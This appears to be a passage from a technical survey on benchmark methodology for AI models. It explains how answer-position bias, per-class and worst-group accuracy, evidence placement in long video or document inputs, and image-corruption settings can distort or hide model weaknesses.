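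If a model falls back on A only when it can't tell the options apart, its overuse of A will increase on a hard benchmark because it is unsure more often, even if the preference itself doesn't grow with difficulty. Whether or not the preference grows, a low RStd on an easy benchmark doesn't show that the model will treat positions evenly on a harder one.

Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?*, found strong preferences for certain answer positions on a hard video task. Each question gave the model an episode of a television series and five possible orders in which a named character changed outfits. On 129 questions about *The Big Bang Theory*, InternVL2-8B scored 38.0% and chose E 42% of the time, although E was correct on only 24% of questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 37.2% and chose E 36% of the time. LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B scored 23.3%, close to the 20%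 expected from guessing, and chose A on 65% or 70% of questions (the paper gives both figures).

Al-Ratrout and colleagues tested these counts against an even split across the five letters, but the answer key wasn't evenly split, so this isn't quite the right comparison. InternVL2-8B still favored E relative to the key. It chose E about 54 times and E was correct about 31 times, so at least about 23 of those choices were wrong. The study used one option order, so the counts can't show whether the models preferred the letter, the position or something about the options that appeared there.

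A model that defaults to one letter can also look stable. When Al-Ratrout and colleagues replaced the character named in the question with another, which should usually change the right answer, LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B kept its letter on 86% of 124 questions. It would probably also keep its letter if an evaluator reworded the question or blurred the video, so its flip rate in those tests would be low. The evaluator would have to move the options to detect the default.

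Position scores can miss a model's preference for the content of an option, wherever it stands. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias*, asked vision-language models where one object was relative to another. They selected 55 cases in which a model always chose correctly between two directions, such as left and right, but failed once they added a third, such as behind. In these cases the share of questions answered correctly in every order fell by 97.8 points on average, and 97.7% of the wrong answers were the new direction. Adding an irrelevant word such as "violin" lowered the share by only 16.7 points. A model that wrongly picks "behind" in every order has zero recall at every position, so its RStd and flip rate are both zero. Ma and colleagues selected the most extreme cases, so the drop isn't typical, but seven of their nine models produced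 at least one such case.

### Repairing the test

If letters and positions distort the results, an evaluator could change the test instead of reporting the distortion in detail. *ABCD* proposes replacing every letter with the same dash, asking the model to write out the full text of its answer, and using a small embedding model (which turns text into lists of numbers that can be compared) to find the option closest to that answer. This needs one call per question and about 3% more computing time.

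The paper tested 13 open models on five benchmarks, moving the correct option through every position. It divided the variance in accuracy across these positions under the new method by the variance under standard letters. The ratio averaged 0.33, so the new method removed about two-thirds of the variance. The ratio was 0.11 on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, but 0.99 on MMLU-Pro, where the variance fell for only 7 of the 13 models and nearly quadrupled for GPT-OSS-20B.

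Some of the variance that the repair removed came from how the test was set up. Except on GPQA, *ABCD* moved the correct option in the prompt's worked examples to the same position as in the test question, so a model could copy the position. Under standard letters, some models scored above 95% by doing this on questions and answers made of random words, where chance is 25%. On GPQA, where the examples were unchanged, the ratio was 0.49, which is probably a better guide to ordinary prompts than 0.33.

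Written answers can also lower accuracy. Hanna and Feng tested a similar method that kept the option letters but had the model answer in text, which software then matched to an option. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MMLU fell from 74.3% to 59.2%, mainly because the software could match only 921 of the 1,140 answers. Its flip rate fell only slightly, from 31.2% to 29.4%. When models wrote their answers without seeing the options, the flip rate was zero by design, but GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 81.8% to 46.7%.

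The other common fix is to ask each question with every rotation of its answer options. The average accuracy over the rotations is a fair estimate of how much a model knows, because every position counts equally. A majority vote over the rotations also removes some of the model's errors. With reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B scored 65.6% on MMLU with a single order and 70.7% with the vote.

Both repairs suit a comparison of models' knowledge, but they hide how accurate a model is in a product that shows it lettered options once, in one order. A user of such a product gets Llama's 65.6%, or a different accuracy if the product's correct answers are not spread evenly over the letters. The invented model with recalls of 95, 85, 75 and 65 for A, B, C and D averages 80% over the rotations. In a form that lists the usual answer last, so that D is correct nine times out of ten and the other letters share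 the rest equally, it would be right only 67% of the time. The model with four recalls of 80 would still be right 80% of the time, yet the repaired test would give the two models the same score.

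## Scores for each content class and subgroup

An evaluator can also group questions by content class, such as a type of object, a school subject or a group of patients, instead of by correct letter. Suppose a benchmark has ten classes of equal size. A model that scores 95% on nine classes and 45% on the tenth averages (9 × 95 + 45) / 10 = 90%, the same as a model that scores 90% on every class. If the weak class made up only 1% of the questions, the first model would average 94.5% and appear better than the second.

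A perturbation can create an accuracy gap between classes. Suppose a model scores 95% on each of ten equally sized classes with clean pictures, and blur lowers its score on one class to 45%. Its average accuracy falls by only 5 points, but someone who asks only about that class loses more than half of the right answers.

### Worst class, worst group and disparity

Let A(c) be the accuracy on class c, which is the number of right answers in the class divided by the number of questions in it. The usual class scores are:

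- **Worst-class accuracy** = the smallest A(c) over all classes.
- **Worst-group accuracy** = the smallest A(g) over all groups, where a group combines a correct label with one or more features that shouldn't affect the answer. An example is city cars photographed in the countryside.
- **Disparity index** = the largest A(c) minus the smallest A(c).

The uneven model has a worst-class accuracy of 45% and a disparity index of 50 points, while the even model has 90% and 0. These scores use only the most extreme classes. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, uses all of them:

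G = Σ over i and j of |A(i) − A(j)| / (2 × K² × Ā)

Here K is the number of classes and Ā is their mean accuracy. G is 0.05 for the uneven model. If every class accuracy halved, the disparity index would halve too, but G would stay at 0.05.

### Certified robustness by class

Interest in class-wise robustness grew out of adversarial training, in which an image classifier is trained on altered pictures so that it can withstand small, deliberately misleading changes. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) traces this interest to three papers from 2021. Benz and colleagues found that a classifier's accuracy on pictures altered in this way could differ by more than 30 points between classes. Xu and colleagues named this the "robust fairness" problem and proposed giving weak classes more weight in training. Tian and colleagues showed that the weak classes followed a systematic pattern.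 Most later work also changed how classifiers are trained, whereas GF-Score measures the differences between classes in existing classifiers.

It starts from an earlier measure, the GREAT Score, which gives each picture a local score:

g = √(π/2) × max(p(correct label) − p(best wrong label), 0)

where p is the classifier's probability for a label. The score is a certified lower bound, meaning that any change to the picture smaller than g is guaranteed to leave the answer the same. The GREAT Score averages g over all pictures, and GF-Score averages it within each class. The class scores, weighted by class size, add up exactly to the overall score.

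Shah and colleagues tested 17 classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Cat was the weakest class for 13 of them and dog for the other four. Shah and colleagues attribute this to the resemblance between cats and dogs, since the classifiers had different training methods. Here are three of the 17:

| Classifier | Overall score | Weakest class | Strongest class | Disparity index | Gini coefficient |
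|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augustin_WRN_ext | 0.526 | 0.335 (cat) | 0.654 | 0.319 | 0.105 |
| Augustin2020 | 0.488 | 0.218 (cat) | 0.652 | 0.435 | 0.142 |
| Wu2020 | 0.105 | 0.047 (dog) | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.194 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that more robust classifiers tend to treat classes less equally. By the disparity index, Wu2020 is the fairest of the 17 classifiers and Augustin2020 the least fair. But Augustin2020 is more robust on its weakest class than Wu2020 is on its strongest, and Wu2020's gap between classes is small only because all its scores are close to zero. The Gini coefficient mostly falls as overall robustness rises, which reverses the conclusion. The apparent conflict between robustness and fairness therefore depends on measuring inequality as an absolute gap.

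Two of the five classifiers tested on ImageNet had a worst-class score of 0.000. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and the lowest of that many scores tends to be low partly by chance. The local score is also zero whenever the classifier gets the unaltered picture wrong, so if a class scores zero, the classifier was already getting its pictures wrong, or right only by a very small margin, before any attack.

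### Worst-group accuracy in larger models

Worst-group accuracy can reveal whether a model relies on a shortcut, such as guessing a car's type from the background. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, measured it for 194 openly available CLIP-type vision-language models. These models compare a picture with a short caption for each possible label and pick the label whose caption fits best, rather than writing an answer.

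In one test, CelebA, models classify whether a celebrity has blond hair. Its four groups combine hair color and gender, and blond men are the smallest group. In the other, UrbanCars, models classify a car as a city or country type. Each car is pasted onto a city or country background, next to a city or country object such as a traffic light or a cow. The combinations of car, background and object type make eight groups, and in some of them both the background and the object suggest the wrong answer.

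To isolate the effect of size, Sarridis and colleagues found 11 series of models in which only the size of the image network varied. They compared every smaller model with every larger one in its series, for a total of 26 pairs.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change with size, in points | +2.63 | −0.56 | −4.22 |
| Pairs in which the larger model did better / worse | 25 / 1 | 10 / 16 | 12 / 13 |

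Despite the fall of 4.22 points on UrbanCars, larger models did worse in only about half of the pairs. The change also varied by model family. From the smallest to the largest model in each series, worst-group accuracy fell in all five SigLIP series, by 5 to 32 points. Among the other six series, it rose in four, by 6 to 8 points, stayed the same in one and fell by 46 points in one. ImageNet accuracy rose in all 11 series.

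Choosing a model by ImageNet accuracy is risky if worst-group accuracy matters. Three models with ImageNet accuracies of 83.0%, 83.1% and 85.0% had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 86.4% and 73.6% on UrbanCars. Across all 194 models, the rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and worst-group accuracy was 0.68 for CelebA and 0.27 for UrbanCars. Because ImageNet is a different test from CelebA and UrbanCars, these figures can't show whether average and worst-group accuracy are correlated within one benchmark.

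Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars correlated more strongly with the amount of training data (0.41) than with the number of parameters (0.05). When Sarridis and colleagues replaced their own captions with a standard set of 80 templates, the correlation with the number of parameters rose to 0.19.

### Pictures that contradict common sense

*CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies class scores to multiple-choice questions about 300 pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair is ordinary, such as a hand with five fingers, and the other has an unexpected detail, such as a sixth finger. There are 100 pairs each for counting, attributes (such as a blue banana) and relations (such as mice hunting cats). Both pictures in a pair have the same question and options. The test compares two classes of picture that are otherwise closely matched. The altered detail isn't a perturbation in the strict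 sense, because it changes the right answer.

On four-option questions, eight leading models from early 2026 averaged 92.6% on the ordinary pictures and 66.9% on the altered ones, a drop of 25.7 points (the paper's text gives 25.20, but its eight model results average 25.70). On yes-or-no questions, the same models dropped 16.39 points. Chen and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the answer options, which always include the answer that common sense suggests. Depending on the model, this option accounted for 58% to 86% of wrong answers on altered pictures, compared with the one third expected if models picked wrong options at random.

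The table gives the multiple-choice accuracy of five of the models on altered pictures, in percent, and their drop from ordinary pictures in points.

| Model | All altered pictures | Attributes | Counting | Relations | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7 | 84.0 | 79.0 | 82.0 | 7.3 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 64.7 | 54.0 | 71.0 | 69.0 | 27.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.7 | 69.0 | 47.0 | 78.0 | 29.3 |
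| GPT-5.4 | 58.9 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 70.7 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 53.3 | 53.0 | 43.0 | 64.0 | 41.0 |

Doubao and Kimi have the same average, but Doubao is weakest on attributes and Kimi on counting. With 100 pictures per category, each score could be off by about 10 points. Smaller differences between categories may be due to chance, but Kimi's 22-point gap between attributes and counting is probably real. Among the narrower subgroups, GPT-5.4 did worst at counting body parts in both formats, and Doubao at unusual temperatures.

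The weakest category also depends on the score used. Across the eight models, accuracy on altered pictures was lowest for counting (62.1%, against 65.1% for attributes and 73.6% for relations). But the drop from ordinary to altered pictures was largest for attributes (28.8 points, against 26.4 for counting). The drop was smaller for counting because the models already scored lower on ordinary counting pictures (88.5%, against 93.9% for attributes).

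A small drop can also come from a bias towards one answer. On yes-or-no questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.3% on altered pictures and 87.7% on ordinary ones. These questions typically ask whether the ordinary version is true, for example whether a chicken has two wings and not six. A model that leans towards "no" therefore scores higher on altered pictures and lower on ordinary ones, and Chen and colleagues suggest that this bias partly explains Gemini's result.

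They also tested different sizes of one model, Qwen3-VL Instruct. Accuracy over both formats rose from 80.8% for the 2-billion-parameter version to 93.0% for the 32-billion one on ordinary pictures, and from 36.2% to 50.8% on altered ones. The gap between the two classes narrowed only slightly, from 44.7 points to 42.2.

Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, propose a score for a similar benchmark because an average over different kinds of question may conceal a model's weak spots. Each picture has six questions, on matters such as the objects, their colors, their number and how they relate. Their score, Contra-Acc, takes the lowest result among the six questions for each picture and averages these minimums over all pictures:

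Contra-Acc = (1/N) × Σ over i of min over j of p(i, j)

where p(i, j) is the result on question type j for picture i. If answers are simply right or wrong, a picture counts only when all six are right, much as CircularEval counts a question only when every rotation is right. This isn't the same as worst-class accuracy. A model that missed exactly one question per picture, spread evenly over the six types, would have a Contra-Acc of 0 but a worst-class accuracy of 83%.

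Consistency can also differ between classes. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reordered the options for four language models and found a mean consistency of 0.407, with 0.485 on objective questions and 0.328 on questions about beliefs and values. The mean doesn't describe either kind of question well, and accuracy can't replace consistency for belief questions because they have no right answer.

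### Which classes can show robustness

Worst-class accuracy depends on how the evaluator defines the classes. Splitting a class can only lower worst-class accuracy or leave it unchanged, since a class's accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies of its parts, and merging classes can only raise it or leave it unchanged. Kimi's worst score on altered pictures is 47% with the three categories of *CDH-Bench*, but it would be 58% if attributes and counting formed one category. An evaluator could therefore make a model look fragile by splitting classes or robust by merging them. Fixing the classes before seeing the results removes most of this freedom.

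Some classes are also harder than others even on unperturbed inputs. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) used CLIP to identify 196 kinds of car. For each picture, the method returned a set of possible labels that was large enough to include the right one 90% of the time on average. For the worst class, the set included the right label only 18% of the time, well below the 56% floor that the paper set to allow for chance variation. The pictures were unperturbed, so the gap came from the unequal difficulty of the classes. On photographs of food, an easier task, corruption produced a similar gap. A low worst-class score on perturbed pictures can have either cause, and the evaluator needs each class's clean accuracy to tell them apart.

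Rare or poorly recognized classes can make a model look more robust than it is. Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, attacked models that compare two aerial or satellite pictures and label what has changed on the ground. They measured the share of each model's F-score that the attack removed. The F-score combines how many real changes a model finds with how many of its reported changes are real. On one dataset, a model called HRSCD4 lost 98% of its overall F-score, the largest loss among six models. Yet it lost 0% on water, greenhouses and bridges, because its F-score for these classes was already zero on clean pictures. Each of these classes appeared in less than 0.5% of the changes. Another model, EGMSNet, had an F-score of 69% on greenhouses and lost 81% of it.

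Ranking the two models by their losses on greenhouses would favor the one that never finds any, because its score cannot fall. Yu, Xu and Ghamisi therefore argue that a class's loss is informative only if the class is common enough and the model recognizes it reasonably well on clean images. They report each class's frequency and clean score next to its loss.

On a multiple-choice test, the baseline for accuracy is chance rather than zero. Suppose blur lowers a model's accuracy from 95% to 80% on four-option questions about animals and from 30% to 27% on four-option questions about medical scans. Guessing would give 25%, so the model loses about a fifth of its advantage over guessing on animals and three-fifths on scans. The raw drops, 15 points for animals and 3 for scans, make the model look more robust on scans. The three-fifths loss is still weak evidence, because with 100 questions about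 scans, a 3-point change is only three answers.

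## Scores for each segment of the input

A model may use evidence at the start of a long video or document list better than the same evidence in the middle. A single accuracy for the whole benchmark doesn't show this difference. To measure it, an evaluator keeps the question, options and evidence the same, moves the evidence to different positions, and scores the model separately at each one.

A segment here is one of those places, whether a stretch of a video, one image in a set or one slot in a list of documents. Other papers use the word differently. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (Wu and Albreiki, 2025) uses it for a slice of a single picture or caption, and *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) uses it for blocks of frames that the test shuffles.

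If a benchmark doesn't move the evidence within the input, each segment's score comes from different questions. *CapMem* (2026) groups questions about first-person video by whether the evidence occurs in the first fifth, middle three-fifths or last fifth. Several models scored lower on the middle segment, but this could be because the questions there were harder. Harder questions are unlikely to fully explain GPT-5.2's lower score, because the drop was much smaller when the model answered from captions of the video.

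### Moving a clip through a video

Xia, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Video-LevelGauge*, moved the evidence within the input. They wrote 1,177 four-option questions about 438 videos, on tasks such as reading text, counting and recognizing actions. They removed questions that a language model could answer without the video. On the final set, GPT-4 without the video scored 31.1%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

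For each question they joined ten clips into one video, averaging 7.2 minutes. One clip, the probe, contains the answer, and the other nine are of the same type. They asked the question ten times, with the probe in a different place each time, and always gave the model six frames from it. They also asked it with the probe alone. The relative score at place i is

RS(i) = S(i) / S_meta

where S(i) is the accuracy with the probe at place i and S_meta is the accuracy on the probe alone. Three numbers summarize the ten relative scores, in percent:

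- **P_mean** is their average.
- **P_ran** is the highest minus the lowest.
- **P_var** is their variance.

Xia and colleagues also label the shape of the curve by fitting a straight line and a parabola to it. If the line fits well, they call the curve stable, rising or falling, depending on the slope. If only the parabola fits, they call it "lost in the middle", and if neither fits, they call it volatile. The rules are loose enough that a steady decline of 4.5 points from the first position to the tenth still counts as stable. The published rule also doesn't check which way the parabola bends, so a model that did best in the middle could be labelled "lost in the middle".

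A composite score adds everything up, with higher values meaning more bias:

CM = 4 × P_ran + 3 × (100 − P_mean) + 3 × P_var

The table shows five of the 27 models, with CM calculated from this formula.

| Model | S_meta | P_mean | P_ran | P_var | Shape | CM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.2 | 89.6 | 12.4 | 11.7 | lost in the middle | 116 |
| VideoRefer | 77.4 | 80.2 | 5.4 | 2.6 | falling | 89 |
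| T-Star | 69.4 | 72.6 | 6.1 | 5.0 | volatile | 122 |
| InternVL3-78B | 74.2 | 97.1 | 3.9 | 2.8 | stable | 33 |
| GLM-4.5V, reasoning | 79.9 | 97.8 | 2.7 | 1.0 | stable | 20 |

Multiplying S_meta by P_mean gives a model's average accuracy over the ten places, about 61% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 62% for VideoRefer. The two models would score about the same on an ordinary benchmark, but Qwen's relative score varies more than twice as much from place to place. VideoRefer loses about a fifth of its accuracy wherever the probe is placed.

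The composite score combines these two kinds of loss. T-Star, which searches a video for relevant frames, has a worse composite score than Qwen2.5-VL-7B although its range is half as large. Most of its score of 122 comes from low accuracy throughout the video. Xia and colleagues suggest that its first round of sampling may miss the short probe.

Relative scores can also make a weak model look better than it is. LLaMA-VID has a P_mean of 81.1, but it scored only 31.2% on the probe alone, so its average accuracy over the ten places was about 25%, the same as guessing.

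Five of the six commercial models had a P_ran of 3.3 or less, and Xia and colleagues rank Gemini 2.5 Pro as the least biased of all. Most leading open models varied more. Larger versions of a model usually varied less than smaller ones, although InternVL3-9B (2.7) had a smaller range than InternVL3-78B (3.9).

A model's range can be much larger on one task than over all questions. InternVL3-78B's range was 3.9 over all questions but 21.4 on counting questions, presumably because the places where it scores poorly differ between tasks and average out. Some of the difference is noise, since tasks have fewer than 200 questions on average and the gap between the highest and lowest scores is above zero by chance alone. When Xia and colleagues varied the number of frames sampled from the probe, LLaVA-OV-7B's range over all questions went from 8.0 to 4.2 to 6.5 with no clear trend, so differences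 of a few points between models' ranges may not be reliable.

### Sets of images and lists of documents

In Video-LevelGauge, only one clip matters to the question. *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2025) introduces Position-wise Question Answering, a task in which every segment matters. The researchers took single-picture questions from an existing benchmark and grouped the pictures that shared a question. The model sees 5, 10, 15 or 20 pictures with one question, such as how many cats there are, and returns a list with one answer per picture. The accuracy of the third answer, for example, is the score for the third position. For each number of pictures, the researchers built 1,000 examples and added four reshuffled versions of each, for a total of 5,000, so that hard pictures wouldn't collect in one position.

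The open models did best on late pictures. With 10 pictures, OpenFlamingo's accuracy was 51.8% at the first position and 59.7% at the last. With 20 pictures, it was 36.8% and 50.2%. Random guessing would have scored 34.5%, so the model was barely using the first pictures. GPT-4o did well at both ends and poorly in the middle, but the contrast between open and proprietary models rests on GPT-4o alone, the only proprietary model in this test.

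Tian and colleagues traced the preference for later images to the way these models process images in sequence, where each image can draw on earlier ones but not later ones. When they let every image draw on all the others, or on none, accuracy became more even across positions but also fell, so evenness is not an improvement in itself. Combining the original processing with the version in which every image draws on all the others raised accuracy on ordinary multi-image benchmarks by 2 to 3 points on average.

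Models can show the opposite preference when the input is a list of documents. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Lost at the End*, gave models a picture, a question about it and ten passages from Wikipedia, one of which contained the answer. They put the useful passage first, fifth or last and kept the other nine in the same order. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy was 45.2% with the useful passage first, 32.3% with it fifth and 28.6% with it last. For all three models of this size, on both question sets, accuracy was 16 to 26 points higher with the passage first than with it last. The gap was no smaller when they removed the picture, so it seems to come from how the models read text.

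The 32-billion-parameter version of the same model still had a gap of 10.5 points. It scored 2.6 points higher than the 7-billion version when the useful passage came first, and more than 8 points higher at each of the other two positions. An evaluator who always put the useful passage first would have missed most of the improvement.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B was weakest in the middle of a video but at the end of a document list, so a model's curve for one kind of input doesn't necessarily hold for another.

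### When a summary of the segment scores cancels

With ten or twenty places, evaluators usually reduce the curve to one number, and gains at one place can then offset losses at another. Here are four invented models with the same average accuracy, in percent:

| Accuracy at first, middle, last | Average | First − last | Best − worst | Middle − mean of the ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 70, 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
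| 80, 50, 80 | 70 | 0 | 30 | −30 |
| 60, 90, 60 | 70 | 0 | 30 | +30 |
| 85, 70, 55 | 70 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

First minus last gives the second model, which loses 30 points in the middle, the same score as a model with no weak place.

Xu, Wu and Chang (2026) found this pattern in real results in *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs*. They gave nine models two or four videos at once and asked for a summary of each, rotating the order so that every video appeared once in every position. They scored the summaries by coverage, the share of a human-written reference summary that the model's summary includes. For most videos another model, GPT-5.1, judged coverage sentence by sentence, and for news videos software matched phrases.

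Directional Positional Bias (DPB) compares early places with late ones. For P videos, with coverage C(p) at place p,

DPB = Σ w(p) × C(p) / Σ C(p), where w(p) = (2p − P − 1) / (P − 1)

With four videos, the weights are −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, so a negative score means the model covers early videos better than later ones. Xu and colleagues calculate this score for each input and average the results. The Middle-Edge Gap (MEG) is the mean coverage at positions 2 and 3 minus the mean coverage at positions 1 and 4.

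For Qwen3-VL-8B on short videos of household activities, coverage at the four positions was 43.9%, 41.2%, 40.5% and 42.9%. MEG was −2.6 points, but DPB was only −0.4% because coverage was nearly equal at the two ends. InternVL3.5-14B on short leisure videos had a DPB of 0.07% and an MEG of −2.65 points.

These gaps are small. Each comes from 27 groups of videos and no margin of error is given, so any one of them could be due to chance. The pattern across settings is stronger evidence. MEG was negative in 33 of the 42 four-video results for open models, compared with about half expected by chance. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, it was negative in 5 of 12.

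Vague summaries can also produce a DPB near zero. Xu and colleagues point out that a model that omits the details of every video treats all parts of the video equally, while a better model may look more biased because it has more detail to lose. DPB and MEG should therefore be reported with the coverage scores.

A score that never lets places cancel is the Position Sensitivity Index from *Who is in the Spotlight* (2025), a study of models that answer from several retrieved documents or charts:

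PSI_p = mean accuracy at the p best places − mean accuracy at the p worst places

With p = 1, PSI is the best accuracy across positions minus the worst. When GPT-4o answered questions about three charts, only one of them relevant, its accuracy was 73.3% with the relevant chart first, 70.6% with it second and 81.3% with it third. Accuracy with the relevant chart first minus accuracy with it last is −7.9 points, and PSI is 10.7 points.

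PSI doesn't show which position has the lowest accuracy, and it tends to grow with the number of positions tested. GPT-4o's rose from 10.7 with three charts to 15.2 with twenty. Even if chance were the only cause, the best and worst of twenty positions would usually be further apart than the best and worst of three. *Who is in the Spotlight* attributes such increases to stronger bias with more documents. The study averaged over ten random runs, which reduces the effect of chance but doesn't remove it.

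### How the evaluator's choices affect the scores

The evaluator chooses the boundaries between segments, and merging segments can hide a weak one, as it can with content classes. Suppose a model scores 80% at nine of ten places in a video and 20% at the fifth. The gap between its best and worst scores is 60 points. With the three bins that *CapMem* uses, the middle bin averages six places and scores (5 × 80 + 20) / 6 = 70%. The other two bins score 80%, so the gap shrinks to 10 points.

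Inserted evidence may also look artificial and be easier to find, since a clip from another video brings a sudden change of scene. However, Xia and colleagues found similar curves for a natural long video and for their joined clips, which suggests that joining clips doesn't distort the result much. The background can also affect the result. *LongVPO* (2026) describes a test that hides evidence among meaningless padding frames, and accuracy still depended on how far the evidence was from the question. But when Xia and colleagues compared backgrounds of equal length, bias was milder with blank frames and short videos than with long videos, and strongest when the background included text. Tests with empty padding may therefore understate the bias.

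When the input is a list of documents, the passages other than the useful one can be real search results, as in *Lost at the End*. In one question set, the search did not find the useful passage for 142 of the 496 questions, so it was inserted artificially. Leaving those questions out raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points at each position of the useful passage, and accuracy still varied with position in the same way.

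In *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash found all 26 facts placed at different positions in a very long document. This rules out a large weakness in finding simple facts at particular positions, but a model with perfect scores on an easy test could still do worse on harder questions about some parts of the input.

### When order carries meaning

Moving a segment tests robustness only if the correct answer stays the same, which may not hold for questions that refer to an image by its position. When Paruchuri and colleagues dropped such questions, they removed 52 of 70 from Mantis-Eval, a multi-image benchmark, but only 5 of 200 from MedFrameQA.

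When Tian and colleagues reshuffled the images of existing benchmarks, they left out video questions for the same reason, but they kept all of Mantis-Eval because they judged that most of its questions didn't depend on image order. On Mantis-Eval, 21% to 39% of open models' answers changed between the best and worst orders. If Paruchuri and colleagues' sample is typical, many of those changes could have been correct responses to a changed question. Position-wise Question Answering avoids this problem because each answer moves with its picture.

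Questions about video often depend on the order of events. *RTime-QA* (2025) pairs each video with a copy played backwards and gives credit only if the model answers correctly on both. Random guessing on four-option questions would earn credit 6.25% of the time. A model that ignored frame order would appear perfectly robust in a test that shuffles the frames, but would do badly on *RTime-QA*.

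## Scores for each image corruption and prompt format

Tests on corrupted images usually report one number, the mean accuracy or mean drop in accuracy over every corruption type and severity level. This mean is hard to interpret for current vision-language models because accuracy does not fall steadily as corruption gets more severe, and the same severity level can do much more harm for one type than for another. A few settings lower accuracy far more than the average setting does, so evaluators can't rely on testing only the strongest level of a few types.

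### What VLM-RobustBench measured

Saxena and colleagues tested 49 kinds of change to an image. Of these, 42, including blur, fog, rotation and JPEG compression, come at three severities. The other seven, such as turning the image upside down or inverting its colors, are either on or off, which makes 42 × 3 + 7 = 133 settings in total. The figures below come from the paper's first version, from March 2026, which covers 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. A later version covers 15 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and reaches the same main conclusions.

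The questions are a fifth of those in two benchmarks, MMBench (869 questions) and MMMU-Pro, which has harder questions from many academic subjects. The scores are:

- **Visual gain** = accuracy with the clean picture minus accuracy with no picture. For the nine models that answered without reasoning first, it averaged 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro.
- **Relative corruption error (RCE)** = the accuracy drop in one setting divided by the model's visual gain. A 5-point drop is an RCE of about 11% on MMBench and 42% on MMMU-Pro.
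- **Worst-case drop** = the largest drop in any of the 133 settings.
- **Severe-failure rate** = the share of settings with a severe drop, judged on a relative scale. A separate "catastrophic" count uses a fixed limit of 10 points.
- **Low-severity scores** = the same scores computed over the 42 mildest settings alone.

On MMBench, Qwen3-VL-30B has a mean RCE of 3.5% and a visual gain of 47.7 points, so its mean drop is 0.035 × 47.7, or about 1.7 points. Its worst drop, 29.4 points, occurs when the image is upsampled (enlarged with interpolated pixels) by a factor of six. Sixfold upsampling, strong elastic distortion (23.2 points), threefold upsampling (11.8) and strong zoom blur (10.9) together account for about a third of the total loss. The drop averages about 1.1 points across the other 129 settings. Accuracy rose slightly in 39 settings, which lowers the mean drop further.

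The table gives MMBench results for five of the models, with accuracy in percent and drops in points.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Worst-case drop | Settings with a drop over 10 | Settings with a gain | Drop from mild glass blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7 | 29.4 | 5 | 39 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4 | 26.3 | 3 | 32 | 7.0 |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4 | 33.9 | 3 | 23 | 6.3 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3 | 30.6 | 11 | 5 | 10.7 |
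| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3 | 32.1 | 9 | 8 | 10.7 |

Molmo2-8B is the most fragile of the 11 models by worst-case drop, but among the most robust by the number of settings that break it. InternVL3.5-4B is the most fragile by that count, with 13 of the 133 settings breaking it on the relative scale, compared with 5 for Qwen3-VL-30B. The worst-case drop barely separates the models, because sixfold upsampling is the worst setting for all of them and lowers each model's score by 26 to 34 points.

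Saxena and colleagues also computed mean corruption error, the ImageNet-C score, with Gemma-3-12B as the reference network. Qwen3-VL-30B scored 62.9%, almost the same as the ratio of its error rate on clean pictures (9.3%) to Gemma's (14.7%), which is 63%. For every other model, the two figures are within about 7 points of each other. The average includes so many mild corruption settings that the score mostly reproduces the ranking on clean pictures.

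RCE separates the effect of corruption from clean accuracy, but it becomes unstable when the visual gain is small. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B had an RCE above 100% in two settings, meaning it did worse with corrupted images than with none. Its accuracy dropped by only 7.4 points in each, so its visual gain must be smaller than that. Its mean RCE of −6.8% therefore means that accuracy improved by about half a point at most. The model scored above its clean accuracy in 74% of the settings, probably because it hardly used the images on these questions.

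A model can look less robust when it gets better at using the images. Reasoning raised the clean accuracy of Qwen3-VL on MMMU-Pro from 31.5% to 43.5% for the 4-billion-parameter version and from 35.2% to 50.0% for the 8-billion-parameter version. However, 13% of settings lowered accuracy by more than 10 points with reasoning, while none did without it.

### When milder corruption does more harm

Glass blur, which scrambles nearby pixels to imitate frosted glass, lowers MMBench scores by an average of 8.1 points at its mildest level. Darkening a picture to a tenth of its brightness lowers them by 1.6. For the InternVL3.5 models, the drop from glass blur shrinks as severity rises, from 9.8 points at low severity to 8.3 at medium and 7.1 at high. One possible reason is that raising the severity widens the smoothing, which may also smooth away the scrambled pixels. Testing only the strongest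 level would therefore underestimate the harm.

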